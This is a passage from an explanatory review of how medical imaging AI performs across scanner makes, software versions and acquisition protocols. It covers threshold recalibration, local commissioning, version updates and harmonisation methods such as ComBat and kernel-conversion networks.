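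The AI's ranking was as accurate on the new cases as on the old records, with a per-breast AUC of 0.98 on both. The figure for the new cases is somewhat inflated because the researchers followed them for only three months and counted only the 73 cancers that screening found, so cancers that everyone missed could not lower it.

The researchers attribute the shift to three changes over the eight years between the two sets of images, and these affect the results in different ways:

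- The services had introduced newer machines, including the Dimensions. A new machine can change the AI's scores directly.
- Human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2. Their behaviour cannot change the AI's scores, but it widens the gap between the AI and the reader, which the researchers used as their target.
- The mix of cases varied from week to week, and cancer was more common in the second period than in the first. With cancer in only 0.8% of the women, its frequency could hardly have moved the AI's recall rate by several points. Differences in age or breast density might have had more effect.

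Given the retrospective comparison of the two Hologic models, new equipment is the most likely main cause of the excess flags. But the researchers did not measure how much each change contributed, and the before-and-after figures do not isolate the effect of the new threshold. At service 1, the first reader's recall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% between the two periods, perhaps because more of the later mammograms looked suspicious. If so, the fall in the AI's recall rate from 11.3% to 6.7% understates the effect of the higher threshold.

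### Three devices in St Gallen

The Swiss programme that Blum and colleagues studied used machines from three manufacturers, and each of its six sites had one type of machine at a time. At a threshold of 23, the overall flag rate was 18.6%, but this was an average of very different rates.

| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
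| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found by screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Flagged at shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Device's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
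| 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity | 78% to 94% | 60% to 90% | 70% to 99% |

Differences in the women's age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was their first screening do not explain the low Philips scores. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for these factors, the average score was still about 10 points lower on Philips than on the other two devices.

Giving each device its own threshold cut the overall flag rate from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers flagged from 109 to 111 out of 130. The AI flagged four more cancers on Philips machines and two fewer on Siemens machines. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from fewer false alarms, mostly among women examined on Siemens machines. The new flag rate was still twice the 6.3% of examinations that the programme's radiologists normally discuss in a consensus conference.

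These figures probably make the separate thresholds look better than they are, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested them on the same mammograms. A threshold chosen this way suits the particular cancers in the sample, including any that scored high or low by luck. The problem is worst where there are few cancers, as on Philips, where a single cancer changes the sensitivity by almost three percentage points. Blum and colleagues redrew their sample 10,000 times and got similar results, but the redrawn samples contained the same women, so they could not replace a test on new ones. The Aberdeen researchers set part of their data aside, but Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to do this.

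Blum and colleagues conclude that the AI performed poorly on Philips even with a threshold set for that device, and that a programme might have to stop using an AI on such a device. The evidence for poor performance is weaker than the evidence that the scores run on a different scale, because the confidence intervals for the three devices overlap widely. In addition, the statistical rule used to set the thresholds happened to result in the AI flagging only 8.4% of women on Philips. If it had flagged 12.9%, as on Siemens, it might have found more of the 35 cancers.

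The Philips result is still a concern. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 94.3% on the same machines, so most of the cancers were visible in the images. This comparison favours the radiologists, as it does in the programme as a whole, but it favours them equally on the other two devices.

Blum and colleagues suspect the AI was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at its developer, iCAD, told them the company had used about six million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. iCAD has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check this explanation. Differences in detectors, radiation dose, positioning or image processing could also have contributed.

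The difference in scale could mislead radiologists even if a programme used no threshold. Half the cancers found by screening on Philips machines scored 28 or less. A quarter of all mammograms from Siemens machines scored 21 or more, and the great majority of these came from healthy women. A radiologist who had learned from Siemens images that scores in the twenties are unremarkable might dismiss a typical cancer on a Philips image.

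### Thresholds from another manufacturer's images

Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems on a large collection of Swedish screening mammograms from GE and Philips machines. For each system, they used one manufacturer's images to choose the threshold at which it would detect as many cancers as two radiologists did, then applied that threshold to the other manufacturer's images. The table gives the range of results across the three systems, relative to using a threshold set on images from the same manufacturer.

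| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE | Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips | GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |

In the worst case, healthy women would have received more than five times as many false alarms. In the opposite direction, there would have been far fewer false alarms, but the AI would have missed up to a third of the cancers it should have found. Ages, breast density and the proportion of women with cancer were similar across the sites, so Schurz and colleagues do not think differences between the women were the main cause.

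The Swedish and Swiss results differed in opposite ways between GE and Philips machines. In Sweden, a threshold set on GE images was too low for Philips images, and all three AI systems ranked cases better on Philips than on GE. In St Gallen, the GE threshold of 30 would have been much too high for Philips, the device on which the AI seemed to do worst. The difference therefore depends on the combination of AI product and machine, so a programme cannot rely on a general rule such as "lower the threshold for Philips".

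Images from one manufacturer's machines can differ too. Two of the Swedish regions used GE equipment, yet the AI systems' AUCs differed significantly between them. Schurz and colleagues suggest that differences in machine models, software versions and local settings were responsible.

They also found that mixing images from different years can be dangerous. When they set thresholds using mammograms of healthy women from the early years of the collection and women with cancer from the later years, false positives rose by 87% to 130%. They attribute this mainly to changes in the machines and their software. A hospital could easily make the same mistake by adding recent cancers to an old set of normal mammograms.

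### Studies that found stable performance

Other researchers have reported that AI works equally well across manufacturers. The largest such study is also the most surprising, because it tested Mia. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran version 2.0 on 275,900 examinations from three English centres and one Hungarian centre. Each centre contributed images from one manufacturer: Hologic in Leeds, GE in Nottingham, Siemens in Lincolnshire and IMS Giotto in Hungary.

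Mia's performance on its own varied little across the three English centres, with a sensitivity of 76.9% to 79.9% and a specificity of 89.2% to 89.9%, even though the thresholds had not been adjusted to the examinations in the study. Specificity reached 96.1% in Hungary. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the region, but the Hungarian centre was also the only one with Giotto machines, so the data cannot separate the effect of the region from that of the equipment.

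The Aberdeen researchers took their preset threshold of 0.1117 from this evaluation. The same product had passed a test on well over 250,000 examinations before it flagged nearly half the women in Aberdeen. Kheiron funded part of the English and Hungarian study and employed several of its authors, although an outside research organisation did the main statistical analysis. The funding is a reason for caution, but it does not explain the difference in results, since Kheiron also took part in the Aberdeen study.

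Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023) reported similarly reassuring results for another product, Transpara, in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer*. They tested it on 17,777 examinations from one institution, 12,125 from a Siemens model and 5,652 from the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The AUCs for the two machines were almost identical, and the researchers concluded that accuracy did not depend on the manufacturer.

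Riveira-Martin and colleagues' other figures support a narrower conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median score was 5.83 on Siemens and 4.86 on Hologic, a statistically significant difference. At the same threshold, healthy women in the Siemens group also had about a third more false alarms. The researchers suggest that the unequal number of examinations may explain the difference in medians, but a smaller group makes a median less precise without pushing it consistently higher or lower.

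With 81 cancers on Siemens and 33 on Hologic, the study also could not rule out a moderate difference in how well Transpara ranked cases on the two machines. The confidence interval for the difference in AUC ran from −0.05 to 0.07. Transpara probably ranked cases about equally well on both, with a modest difference in scores that was much smaller than ProFound's in St Gallen.

### Why the results differ

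Part of the explanation is the images that developers use for training. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, tested this by training the same kind of network on different sets of mammograms to identify women with dense breasts. One version learned from Hologic images, another from GE images and a third from equal numbers of Hologic, GE and Siemens images. Each training set contained 2,169 women, so the mixed set was more varied but no larger than the others.

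The Hologic version reached an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images and 0.90 on Siemens images, but only 0.56 on GE images, which is close to random guessing. The GE version scored 0.97 on GE images and at most 0.68 on Hologic and Siemens images. The mixed version did best overall but was weaker on GE images than on Siemens images. To check whether these gaps were due to luck, Hickman and colleagues trained five more Hologic versions on separate groups of women. All five scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images.

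In this experiment the ranking itself failed, so changing the threshold could not fix it. One possible reason is that Hologic and Siemens machines use the same detector material, while GE uses a different material and larger pixels. The manufacturers also process their images differently, and Hickman and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. Commercial cancer-detection systems are trained on far more images than these small networks were, so their ranking should suffer less.

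The differences between manufacturers in the clinical studies fit the AI systems' training data fairly well. Transpara's developer had trained it on images from both manufacturers in the Spanish test, and Transpara's AUC hardly differed between them. ProFound's training data probably included few Philips images, and ProFound performed worst on Philips equipment. But training on a manufacturer's images does not guarantee that scores will stay on the same scale across its models and software versions. Kheiron had trained Mia on Hologic images, yet Mia still needed a new threshold for a newer Hologic model and another after the software upgrade.

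The choice of outcome also matters, because the final recall rate can hide an AI's errors. Sharma and colleagues mainly judged Mia as one of two readers. When Mia disagreed with the first human reader, their simulation used the decision that human readers had originally made. If an AI flagged every woman, it would disagree with the first reader about everyone that reader had passed, and the original human decisions would clear nearly all of them. The final recall rate would stay close to normal, but a very large number of cases would need arbitration.

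A badly set threshold would therefore show up mainly as extra arbitration, which rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases in the simulation even with Mia's thresholds working as intended. This does not explain Mia's steady standalone results in England, but it means that unchanged recall under double reading is weak evidence that the AI's threshold suits the equipment. A stable AUC is also weak evidence of this.

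Many studies also set the threshold to suit their own data, which removes a problem that a new clinic would face. Ciurescu and colleagues list how nine studies of screening AI chose their operating points. Three matched the AI's specificity to that of human readers, and two picked the cut-off that worked best on the data they were testing. Only two used the vendor's threshold, and these had the two lowest specificities, 76.3% and 81.0%. The studies differed in country, product and mix of cases, so this is only a hint, but it is consistent with what happened in Aberdeen.

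A manufacturer's name, such as Hologic or GE, is not specific enough to show whether a result applies to a particular clinic. Sharma and colleagues included Hologic images from Leeds, but apparently none from the Dimensions, since the Aberdeen researchers describe Mia as untested on that model. Google's AI gave similar results across manufacturers but different results on two Hologic models. In Aberdeen, the recall rate tripled when the software version changed, even though the manufacturer and model stayed the same.

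## How should a model be tested before it is used with a given scanner and protocol?

A model that works well in one hospital can fail in another with a different machine or software version, so each hospital needs evidence from its own equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for medical physicists, *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026), divides testing into acceptance and commissioning. In acceptance, staff run the model on the manufacturer's own cases and check that it performs as specified. In commissioning, they run it on their own patients' images, covering every scanner, protocol and processing step that will feed it.

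Acceptance testing can reveal a faulty installation, but only commissioning tests whether the model works with the hospital's scanners. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024) say manufacturers should supply expected results and tolerance limits with the reference cases, so that a hospital knows how large a deviation must be to matter.

### Listing the equipment and choosing cases

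Staff first list the manufacturer, model and software version of each scanner that will send images to the AI model, and the protocols used to acquire those images. For CT, the list should include each protocol's dose, reconstruction kernel, slice thickness and noise reduction. Staff should read these settings from the scanners, because a scanner's copy of a protocol can differ from the hospital's master copy.

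British hospitals already keep part of this record, a list that covers their AI software but not their scanners. According to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, regulations have required them since October 2024 to list the software that helps interpret X-ray and other ionising-radiation images, along with its current version.

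The hospital then collects past examinations with known diagnoses. The IAEA suggests considering a year's worth. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends including images of varied quality and, where relevant, low-dose images. It also recommends agreeing before the test begins on what results would be acceptable. Otherwise, staff may find reasons to accept whatever result they get.

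Hospitals often add extra cancer cases to their test samples because few patients have the disease. Those cases should come from the same machines and years as the healthy cases. In a Swedish study by Schurz and colleagues, mixing cases from different periods nearly doubled false positives or increased them even more.

### Holding out whole scanners

If a developer splits images at random into training and test sets, both sets will contain images from the same scanners, so the test will measure performance on familiar equipment. To measure performance on an unfamiliar scanner, the developer must keep all of that scanner's images out of training and tuning. Hickman and colleagues' network, trained on Hologic images, failed on GE images. A random split of the Hologic images would not have revealed this failure.

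Soliman's classifier for sharp kernels did about as well on a manufacturer missing from its training as on familiar ones, where its AUC was 0.93 to 0.98. The comparison with familiar manufacturers is necessary because, without it, a poor result on a held-out scanner might just mean that its images were difficult. Recognising a kernel is much easier than finding a nodule, so this result does not show that a diagnostic model would transfer as well.

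A hospital that buys a finished product cannot repeat the product's training, but it can ask which scanners supplied the training images. If the hospital's own scanner is not among them, its local test also serves as a test on a scanner held out of training.

### Reporting results for each device

For each combination of scanner model, software version and protocol, the report should give the number of people with and without the disease and the model's sensitivity, specificity, calibration and AUC. A single figure for all devices can hide large differences between them, as the overall flag rate did in St Gallen.

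*ESR Essentials*, guidance from European imaging informatics specialists, also recommends reporting measures that depend on how common the disease is, such as the share of flagged people who have it. Adding extra cancers to the test set raises this share. If a hospital tested the Swiss AI on equal numbers of women with and without cancer, about 82% of the flagged women would have cancer. In the screening programme, the share was 2.6%, with the same sensitivity and specificity. The hospital must therefore weight its results to match the real cancer rate before it calculates this share or checks calibration.

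### Setting the threshold on one sample and testing it on another

Suppose a hospital has 20 cancers and sets the threshold at the third-lowest of their scores. The model flags 18 of them, or 90%. On new cancers it will probably do slightly worse, because the hospital chose the threshold to suit these 20. If the new cancers resemble the old ones and no two scores are equal, the expected sensitivity is:

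Expected sensitivity = k / (n + 1) = 18 / 21 = 86%

Here n is the number of cancers in the first sample and k is the number flagged. The larger problem is chance, because the threshold's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. With 200 cancers and 180 flagged, the expected sensitivity is 89.6% and the plausible range narrows to 85–93%.

Testing the threshold on a second sample shows how well it works on cases that staff did not use to set it, as in Aberdeen. The IAEA advises excluding from this sample every patient whose images staff used for acceptance or for adjusting the model, even if the new images are from a different visit. It also advises repeating acceptance after an adjustment. A large change in results on the manufacturer's cases would suggest that the hospital's images differ substantially from those used in development.

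### Running the model silently

The model should next run in shadow mode, processing live examinations without showing its results to clinicians. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment infographic* (2024) lists this step after independent validation. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that began this way. Staff later reviewed the hidden results and used them to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

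Silent running tests parts of the system that a test on hand-picked old images bypasses. For example, it can reveal that routing software sends the wrong reconstruction or that the model rejects images from one scanner. The IAEA also recommends feeding the model erroneous and poor-quality images in a separate test environment to see how it handles them. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends agreeing beforehand on who will review unusable scans and uncertain results.

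Two weeks of silent running was enough to show that Google's mammography AI flagged too many women in London. Measuring missed disease takes longer. For a tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the Royal College of Radiologists suggests comparing the hidden results with radiologists' reports, having experts settle disagreements, and calculating:

Enhanced detection rate = extra cases found by the AI / all confirmed cases

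If the AI finds four collapsed lungs that the reports missed and there are 50 confirmed cases, the rate is 8%. This audit will not find cases that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because they cause no disagreement. A silent test also cannot show how radiologists will react to the AI's results. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) therefore proposes a limited trial before full deployment.

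### Recording what the test covered

Test results apply to the range of acquisitions tested, which Soliman calls the acquisition envelope. The hospital should record this range, with the number of healthy and diseased cases tested for each entry. For example, the record might show that the hospital tested the model on scans of 600 people, 40 of whom had cancer, from one CT scanner using a soft kernel and 1 mm slices, and never tested it on scans made with the sharp kernel.

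Staff can use the record to set the routing software to keep images from untested protocols away from the model, so that radiologists read them without an AI result. A change in reconstruction may not appear in the image header, so the hospital should also store typical measurements of noise and sharpness from the tested images for comparison with new scans. The IAEA notes that the hospital may need to repeat commissioning for a new scanner.

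### Four kinds of test images

Hospitals and researchers can test a model on past patients, on two reconstructions of the same scan, on phantoms or on digitally altered images.

| Test images | Same anatomy under both settings? | Real scanner images? | Can measure accuracy for disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective local cases | Usually not | Yes | Yes, with enough diagnoses |
| Paired reconstructions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough diagnoses |
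| Phantoms | Yes, but artificial | Yes | No |
| Simulated changes | Yes | No | Only for the simulated change |

Of these, only retrospective local cases reflect the hospital's patients, machines and working habits together, so they are the best basis for a threshold. They are a poor way to explain a difference between two scanners, because each scanner has usually imaged different patients. They also cannot cover a scanner that the hospital has not yet used.

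Comparing two reconstructions of each person's scan removes the differences between patients, so a hospital needs far fewer people to detect a shift in scores. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across people, but the difference between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of only 5. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 5/√100, or 0.5 points. Matching that precision with a separate group for each reconstruction would take 3,200 people per group. Healthy people are enough for measuring a shift in scores, but not sensitivity.

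To make such pairs, the hospital must save some raw data before a planned software upgrade. The pairs cannot show the effect of a new detector, dose or tube voltage.

Some tests can be done on phantoms, artificial objects that stand in for patients. Staff can scan a phantom dozens of times at different doses and voltages, which would be unacceptable with a patient. They can check whether a measurement tool measures an artificial nodule correctly, or whether two reconstructions with the same label differ. But a cancer model's score for a phantom may be meaningless, because the model was trained on scans of people.

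Simulated changes vary in realism. Soliman simulated a lower dose by adding random noise to finished CT images, using the rule that noise is proportional to 1/√(dose fraction), so a quarter of the dose doubles the noise. Soliman designed this method for community hospitals with few resources, and it needs no raw data. However, it does not reproduce the noise texture of a particular scanner and reconstruction kernel.

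A better method inserts noise into the raw data and then reconstructs the images. *RIQE* (2026) describes a public collection of such images from 100 patients, which simulate 10% of the usual dose for chest scans and 25% for abdominal scans. All 100 patients were scanned on Siemens machines, and the low-dose images are still simulated rather than acquired in separate scans.

Simulations can overestimate or underestimate the effect of a change in imaging settings. Soliman's artificial kernel produced too large a change in nodule diameter and too small a change in texture. A hospital can use simulation to choose which settings to test for real, but it should not set a threshold or estimate missed disease from simulated images alone. It also needs results from the unaltered images, because a model may already miss disease on them. In Soliman's pilot, the detector missed all ten nodules in one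 scan before any simulated change.

### Simulated knee X-rays

A simulation can also create the patient. Alzubaidi and Al-Bayaty (2026), in *PSSF*, generated 260 virtual knees belonging to 180 imaginary people, with no arthritis, doubtful arthritis or mild arthritis. They varied the gap between the bones, the bony growths at the joint and the density of the bone, then calculated how much of an X-ray beam would reach each point (x, y) on the detector:

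I(x, y) = I₀ × e^(−Σ μ_i t_i(x, y))

I₀ is the beam's initial intensity, t_i is the thickness of material i in its path, and μ_i is how strongly that material weakens the beam. The simulator then added blur, scattered radiation and noise.

Alzubaidi and Al-Bayaty's study produced three X-rays of each knee, 780 in total: one with a reference protocol, one with a lower dose, and one with a slightly different beam angle and detector distance. Nobody could justify exposing patients repeatedly for such an experiment, and reconstructing the same scan in different ways cannot change the direction of the beam. The study measured brightness, shape and texture in the images and trained three kinds of statistical model to grade arthritis. Models trained only on reference images did worse on the other two protocols. Training on all three recovered much of the loss.

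The study reports no accuracy figures, so the size of the loss and the recovery is unknown. The test set was also small. It held 15% of the virtual people, which implies about eight knees with mild arthritis. The simulator is two-dimensional, approximates scatter, and has never been checked against real X-rays or phantoms. The test was also easy for models trained on mixed protocols, because the test images came from the same three simulated protocols as the training images. The study is a useful example of how to design a cross-protocol test, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how a model will perform on its own knee X-rays.

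### Why an AI update requires a new test

A new version of a model can change the scores, the meaning of a threshold and how the model responds to each scanner. Test results for the old version therefore do not apply to the new one, even if the new one is better on average.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Transpara's highest score, 10, means high risk.

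| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for cancers found by screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers scoring 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Radiologists' false alarms scoring 10 | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |
| All examinations scoring 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |

The new version was better overall. Its high-risk group contained 46 more cancers and 642 more examinations, about 14 for each extra cancer. But 11 cancers found by screening dropped out of the group, including three that two radiologists had both considered at least moderately suspicious. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which used version 1.7, two radiologists read examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. Under that rule, the examinations showing those 11 cancers would have been read by one radiologist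 instead of two after the update.

A hospital should count the cases that cross the threshold in each direction and review those that are no longer flagged, because comparing totals can hide these changes. The number of interval cancers in the high-risk group changed by only one, but 23 entered the group and 24 left it.

All the Norwegian images came from one model of Siemens scanner. The developer trained version 2.1 on more images from other manufacturers' scanners, so the update might have a different effect on those. A programme with several kinds of scanner would need to repeat the comparison on each.

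Updates can also change measurements. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit of a lung nodule tool in which the versions before and after an update disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. The College does not name the product or give the number of scans, and disagreement alone does not show which version was right. For a patient in follow-up, it is safest to measure the old scan again with the new version, so that a difference between versions is not mistaken for growth.

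An update can fix one problem and cause another, so a hospital that tests only the fix may miss the new problem. Carey's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* reports a comparison of two versions of a coronary calcium tool on 110 scans. The old version recognised stents in none of ten patients who had them, and the new version recognised them in eight. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, and 18 cases moved from moderate to minimal risk. Radiologists preferred the old version in 58.2% of cases.

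### Hospitals with too few positive cases

Many hospitals cannot follow this procedure in full because they see too few patients with the disease. At the Swiss cancer rate, a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would have about 29 cancers to test the AI on, including those found within a year of a negative mammogram. If the AI flagged 25 of them, its sensitivity would be 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 95%. Dividing the cancers between two kinds of machine would make each estimate less certain. The IAEA acknowledges that it is difficult to set a clear minimum size for the test set.

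The objection applies much more to sensitivity and calibration than to the flag rate. If the AI flags 12% of 500 women, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Even a small clinic could detect a jump to 30% within a few weeks, but it could not tell whether the AI also ranked cancers less accurately.

Pooling cases gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity. Five such clinics would have about 145 cancers, which would narrow the confidence interval around 86% to 80–91%. They should pool results by scanner model, software version and protocol, because an average across different equipment would hide the differences they need to find. The IAEA suggests borrowing test cases or results from similar organisations. Hospitals can find others with the same AI through a Royal College of Radiologists registry, and the American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging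 AI* describes a learning community of participating sites. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* points to ACR AI-LAB, shared software that lets hospitals evaluate models on their own data, although it does not give them more cancer cases to test on.

Shared reference sets make it easy to compare models or versions, but they may not include scans from the hospital's scanner. Developers may also have trained on the public sets. Soliman's detector was trained on LUNA16, a subset of the LIDC-IDRI collection. The test cases later came from the same collection, so some scans may have been used for both training and testing. A regional body could avoid both problems by keeping its test images private and adding new ones whenever hospitals change their equipment.

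Suppliers are well placed to test rare combinations of scanner and software because they can draw on images from many customers. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to ask whether suppliers repeat their validation after scanner and image-processing updates and whether they support local tests. The American College of Radiology wants suppliers to provide release notes and warn customers before installing a new version. Suppliers have an interest in a favourable result, so a hospital should ask for the number of cancers and the confidence interval in the test results for its exact equipment.

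A small hospital can reasonably combine pooled evidence on sensitivity with its own flag rate and silent test results. This assumes that its scanner behaves like others of the same model and version, which was only roughly true of the five machines in Aberdeen. If nobody has tested the AI on comparable equipment, the hospital should not let it clear patients without a radiologist.

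## Can images or models be made less sensitive to acquisition differences?

If a model fails its test on a particular scanner, the hospital can try to make that scanner's output resemble the model's training data, by changing the protocol or by correcting the measurements or images afterwards. A developer can instead train the model to give the same result regardless of the scanner and settings.

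### Standardising the protocol

Under a standard protocol, staff use the same voltage, dose and slice thickness on every scanner, with the most similar reconstruction kernels the manufacturers offer. This removes differences caused by people's choice of settings, but not those built into the machines.

*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) tested whether a harmonised protocol removes differences between scanners, using a phantom that imitates human anatomy. Researchers scanned the phantom on five CT scanner models from Siemens, Philips and GE, with a dose of 10 mGy and iterative reconstruction. The texture still differed visibly, and the images clustered by manufacturer and by scanner model.

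A common protocol may be enough for measurements that depend less on texture. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* found that 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scanners agreed closely on whole-brain and cortical volumes. For some smaller structures deep in the brain, volumes differed consistently between the two scanner types, although both ranked people in much the same order. A fixed cut-off for those structures would still need adjusting.

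### Adjusting measurements with ComBat

ComBat is a statistical method that geneticists developed to remove differences between laboratory batches. Imaging researchers use it on numbers extracted from images and treat each scanner as a batch. *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping* (2026) gives the model for a measurement y of patient j on scanner i:

y_ij = α + x_ij β + γ_i + δ_i ε_ij

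Here α is the overall average, and x_ij β is the effect of characteristics that the researcher wants to preserve, such as age. The scanner adds a constant γ_i (location) and stretches or shrinks the spread by a factor δ_i (scale). The patient's individual deviation is ε_ij. ComBat estimates the scanner's two effects and removes them:

corrected y_ij = (y_ij − α − x_ij β − γ_i) / δ_i + α + x_ij β

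Suppose a texture measurement in similar patients has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 on scanner A, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 on scanner B. If scanner A is the reference, α is 40, γ_B is 20 and δ_B is 2. With no other characteristics in the model, a reading of 75 on scanner B becomes:

(75 − 40 − 20) / 2 + 40 = 47.5

The patient was 1.5 standard deviations above the average for scanner B and is now 1.5 above the average for scanner A.

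ComBat needs no phantom, but someone must decide what counts as a batch. In Aberdeen, for example, grouping the mammograms by manufacturer or model would have missed the software upgrade. *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (2026) is about how to make that choice.

Removing scanner differences doesn't necessarily improve predictions. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, passed brain MRI scans from six research sites through a pretrained network and applied ComBat to the numbers it produced. After the correction, a simple classifier's score for identifying the site fell from 0.94 to 0, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rahbar then trained classifiers on all sites but one and tested them on the one left out. With ComBat, balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers averaged across groups) rose from 0.580 to 0.616 for predicting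 sex. That gain was not statistically significant, and neither was any gain for predicting autism.

### Converting images from one kernel to another

Reconstructing a CT scan with a different kernel requires the raw data, which are usually no longer available, according to *Continuous Conversion of CT Kernel using Switchable CycleGAN with AdaIN* (Yang, Kim and Ye, 2020). The alternative is to convert the finished image. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* (Krishnan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that do this using measurements of each kernel's sharpness. The measurements require phantom scans, which old image collections often lack.

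A neural network can learn the conversion from examples. If the same raw data were reconstructed with both kernels, developers can compare the network's output with the real target image pixel by pixel. No such pairs exist across manufacturers, so developers often use a cycleGAN. One network converts the image, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish converted images from real ones. The first is trained to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. Another network converts the image back, and any difference from the original counts as an error, which discourages changes to the anatomy.

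Krishnan and colleagues extended this approach to nine kernels in their 2026 study of the National Lung Screening Trial. They added a penalty for changing the average reading of a tissue, then applied the network to 105,191 scans. For scans with both a sharp and a soft version, they checked the emphysema percentage against the value from the real soft image. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for test scans from the trial's first screening round.

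| Conversion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens B50f to B30f | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Siemens B80f to B30f | 28.1 | 3.0 |
| GE BONE to STANDARD | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| GE LUNG to STANDARD | 19.5 | 1.2 |
| Philips D to C | 15.8 | 2.8 |

This is strong evidence that conversion can correct an emphysema measurement within one manufacturer's range. It is less clear that the conversion could run without someone checking the images, because Krishnan and colleagues discarded 999 that failed a visual check when they converted the whole collection to the soft Siemens kernel. On the Philips pairs, simply remapping the brightness values to match the target's distribution brought the lung and muscle closer to the real soft image, on average, than the network did.

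Conversion across manufacturers is harder to achieve and to check because there is no true image for comparison. In the 2025 study, an earlier version of the network converted images from six kernels to the soft Siemens style but removed the emphysema differences for only three kernels.

### Training on varied or simulated acquisitions

Developers can also leave the images unchanged and train the model on such varied appearances that it learns not to rely on any one of them. *TimeLesSeg* (2026), a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI, is trained this way using synthetic images. The training software starts with a map that labels each tissue and lesion, then bends and stretches it at random. It assigns random brightness values to each label and adds the gradual shading that an uneven magnetic field causes. Finally, it simulates a random slice direction, spacing and thickness.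 The correct lesion outline is already known because the software builds each image from the map.

*Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) explains that models trained on images simulated from label maps can process types of image they have never seen, but that the method requires more computing. It suits outlining better than diagnosis, because a simulated image can contain only what is on the map. If nobody has labelled the faint early signs of a disease, the model can't learn them from the simulated images.

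In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) compared pretrained networks on 4,167 images from 17 public collections of brain MRI. They kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise four types of MRI sequence. The table compares balanced accuracy within a collection and on a collection left out of training. Random guessing would score 0.25.

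| Network | Same collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| BrainFM, brain MRI with simulated changes in acquisition | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D, about 22,000 CT and MRI volumes | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 3DINO, about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes | 0.97 | 0.72 |

3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which were trained on many organs and kinds of scan, were significantly better than the untrained network at recognising the sequence, but BrainFM was not. This is only weak evidence for real variety over simulation, because the networks differed in other ways too. The sequence is also an acquisition setting, so a network trained to ignore acquisition may learn to discard it. The broad training helped little when the classifier had to recognise a person's sex, which depends on anatomy. BrainFM scored 0.65, 3DINO 0.65, SAM-Med3D 0.69 and the untrained network 0.64,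 where guessing would score 0.50.

Randomly altering training images can't fully replace using varied real ones. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) cites research in which such alterations helped models perform at new sites, but performance dropped significantly when the training set was small and came from too few sites.

### Training a model to ignore the scanner

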